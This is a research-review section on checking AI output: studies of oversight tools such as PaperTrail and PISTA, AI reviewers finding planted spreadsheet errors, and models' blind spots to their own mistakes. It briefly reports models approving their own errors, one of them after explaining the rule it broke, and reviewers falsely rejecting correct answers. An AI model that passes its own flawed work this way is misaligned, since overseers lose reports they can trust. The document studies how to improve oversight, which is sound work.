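Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, asked researchers at NASA to edit AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. PaperTrail breaks an AI answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and omitted findings. The study compared it with an ordinary display that linked to the source text. The 26 researchers in the analysis trusted the AI less with PaperTrail (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they left about as much of the draft unchanged (0.75 against 0.73, where 1 means no edits). They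 also found PaperTrail harder to use.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the display distracted people from editing, or that people trusted PaperTrail itself enough to offset their doubts about the AI. The study also measured editing by how many words changed, not by whether the changes were right. Rewriting a sound paragraph would raise that count far more than correcting "42%" to "44.8%". The study therefore shows that doubt didn't lead to more rewriting, but it doesn't show that people missed the same number of errors.

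Other tools involve the user earlier. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses after each important step, shows the formula and lets the user correct it. Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with an agent that worked without pausing and then wrote a summary. They explained what the agent had done more fully when they used PISTA. They detected 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the other agent, and completed 53% and 50% of the subtasks, respectively.

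The numbers are too weak to support Sabouri and colleagues' conclusion that good oversight requires taking part in the work rather than better review afterwards. The difference in the number of issues is small, and the count includes issues that the tool pointed out. The rest of the evidence comes largely from interviews. The comparison was also with a bare summary, so the experiment didn't test review with a frozen copy, a comparison of formulas and a register, which give a reviewer much more to work with.

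Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had a similar result in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* when they tested a mode that makes a spreadsheet agent ask questions and agree on a plan before it can edit anything. The 24 participants preferred this mode, but their finished workbooks were not notably better. Microsoft has since added a Plan Mode to Copilot in Excel. All these studies are small enough to have missed a moderate benefit. So far, though, the tools have made checking faster or more pleasant, or made users more sceptical, without clearly increasing the number of errors users correct.

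### How well AI reviewers find planted errors

Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all 12, and the worst, ChatGPT-4o mini, found two. The average was eight, or 67%. This is close to the human average, but the human reviewers checked different spreadsheets. Thorne also doesn't report how many correct cells the models flagged as errors.

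Better models were good at spotting wrong formulas, but many models missed simple slips, such as a unit price of 50 instead of 500. Panko's rates suggest these slips are the easiest errors for people to find. If this difference persists, people and models would complement each other as reviewers.

The second test had only four errors, in formulas that classify triangles, but it was much harder. No model found or fixed the two formulas that returned the wrong side of the triangle. That mistake is like quoting South's share in a sentence about North.

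Large workbooks are harder still. In the debugging part of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, models had to find and repair errors without being told what kinds to look for, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks. Claude restored 87% of the affected cells when the fault was a wrong plus or minus sign, but only 40% when someone had typed fixed numbers where formulas belonged. Formulas that displayed an error such as #REF! were the hardest, and no model restored more than about 22% of those cells. A program can list every #REF! in a second, so the difficulty is evidently in repairing these errors.

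AI reviewers do much better when they have a correct version to compare with. The AI judge that Yen and colleagues used in MBABench received a reference solution with each workbook. It caught 50 of 54 planted errors, including all five in which a typed value replaced a formula. It missed both errors in which a formula lacked the dollar sign that keeps a cell reference fixed when the formula is copied, as in B$5.

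A reviewer rarely has a reference solution for a new financial model. After a small correction, however, the frozen workbook with the new input typed in serves as one. Giving that copy to an AI reviewer should make the review much easier, although this is an inference from a test of newly built workbooks.

### Whether a model misses its own errors

The evidence comes mostly from code and question answering, and results vary by model. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites experiments by Tsui on 14 open non-reasoning models. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the text seemed to come from someone else. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%.

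In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models converted old programs to a newer version of Python and then judged whether the programs still behaved the same. Overall, they caught about 68% of the changes in behaviour. One model approved all its own errors, sometimes after correctly explaining the rule it had broken. Another made the most errors but caught all of them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) similarly found that self-review helped Codex with GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because Claude had already done more checking while writing.

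If a model is biased towards its own work, one easy remedy is to have it review the work in a new conversation, where it can't see how the work was produced. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Using a new conversation raised a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

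Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap model from another company was no better than Claude. Song worked alone and had to discard one set of reviews because it may not have been raw model output. The errors were planted, so the experiment can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes.

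Models from different companies also make some of the same errors. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of over 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of more accurate models were more alike. Like two of Panko's students, two AI reviewers may therefore both miss the hard errors.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers found the most errors, but they also rejected 35% of the correct answers. They made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. At a 35% false alarm rate, a reviewer checking 400 cells with eight errors would flag about 137 correct cells. The rate for spreadsheet cells could be very different,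 so a company should measure it before relying on an AI reviewer.

A model that spots a doubtful answer won't necessarily replace it with a better one. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones on a task with objective answers, yet accuracy didn't improve. An AI reviewer should therefore report suspected errors and not change the file until someone has confirmed them.

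### Dividing the review between programs, AI and people

| Work | Who should do it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare versions, recalculate, and match figures with the register | A program | Tested in part: the DocOps checks caught 94% of planted faults in files that were present and readable |
| Explain differences between the edited workbook and the expected one | An AI reviewer | Tested in part: MBABench's judge had a reference solution |
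| Look for conclusions in the report that no longer fit the figures | An AI reviewer, then a person | Inference |
| Decide which source and definition are right, and look for missing items | A person with the register | Inference |
| Inspect the figures behind an important decision | Two or three people, separately | Tested with students: pooled lists contained 81% to 83% of planted errors |

The program should run first, so that people and models don't spend time on errors that a comparison finds in seconds. The AI reviewer then gets the files, the ledger and the written definitions, but not the first assistant's summary, which might lead it to conclude that the work is sound. It should give the cell or sentence of each suspected error so that a person can look it up. A capable model from another company is a sensible choice, though Song's results don't show that the benefit comes from the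 difference in company.

Human reviewers should write their own lists of errors before they open the AI reviewer's. Otherwise, they may check only the places it flagged and treat the rest as approved. None of these experiments tested that order, but it takes no extra time. For the sales files, one person is enough for most of the work, and a second could independently check the growth rate if the warehouse decision depends on it.

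All of this has to happen before the report goes out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends focusing human review just before steps that are hard to reverse, and warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start clicking without reading. One careful review before sending is probably better than 30 approval requests during the work.

None of these experiments combined all three kinds of reviewer on linked files, so there is no measured detection rate for the three together. If a person and an AI reviewer each found 60% of the errors independently, they would find 84% together. They would find fewer if the same errors were hard for both.
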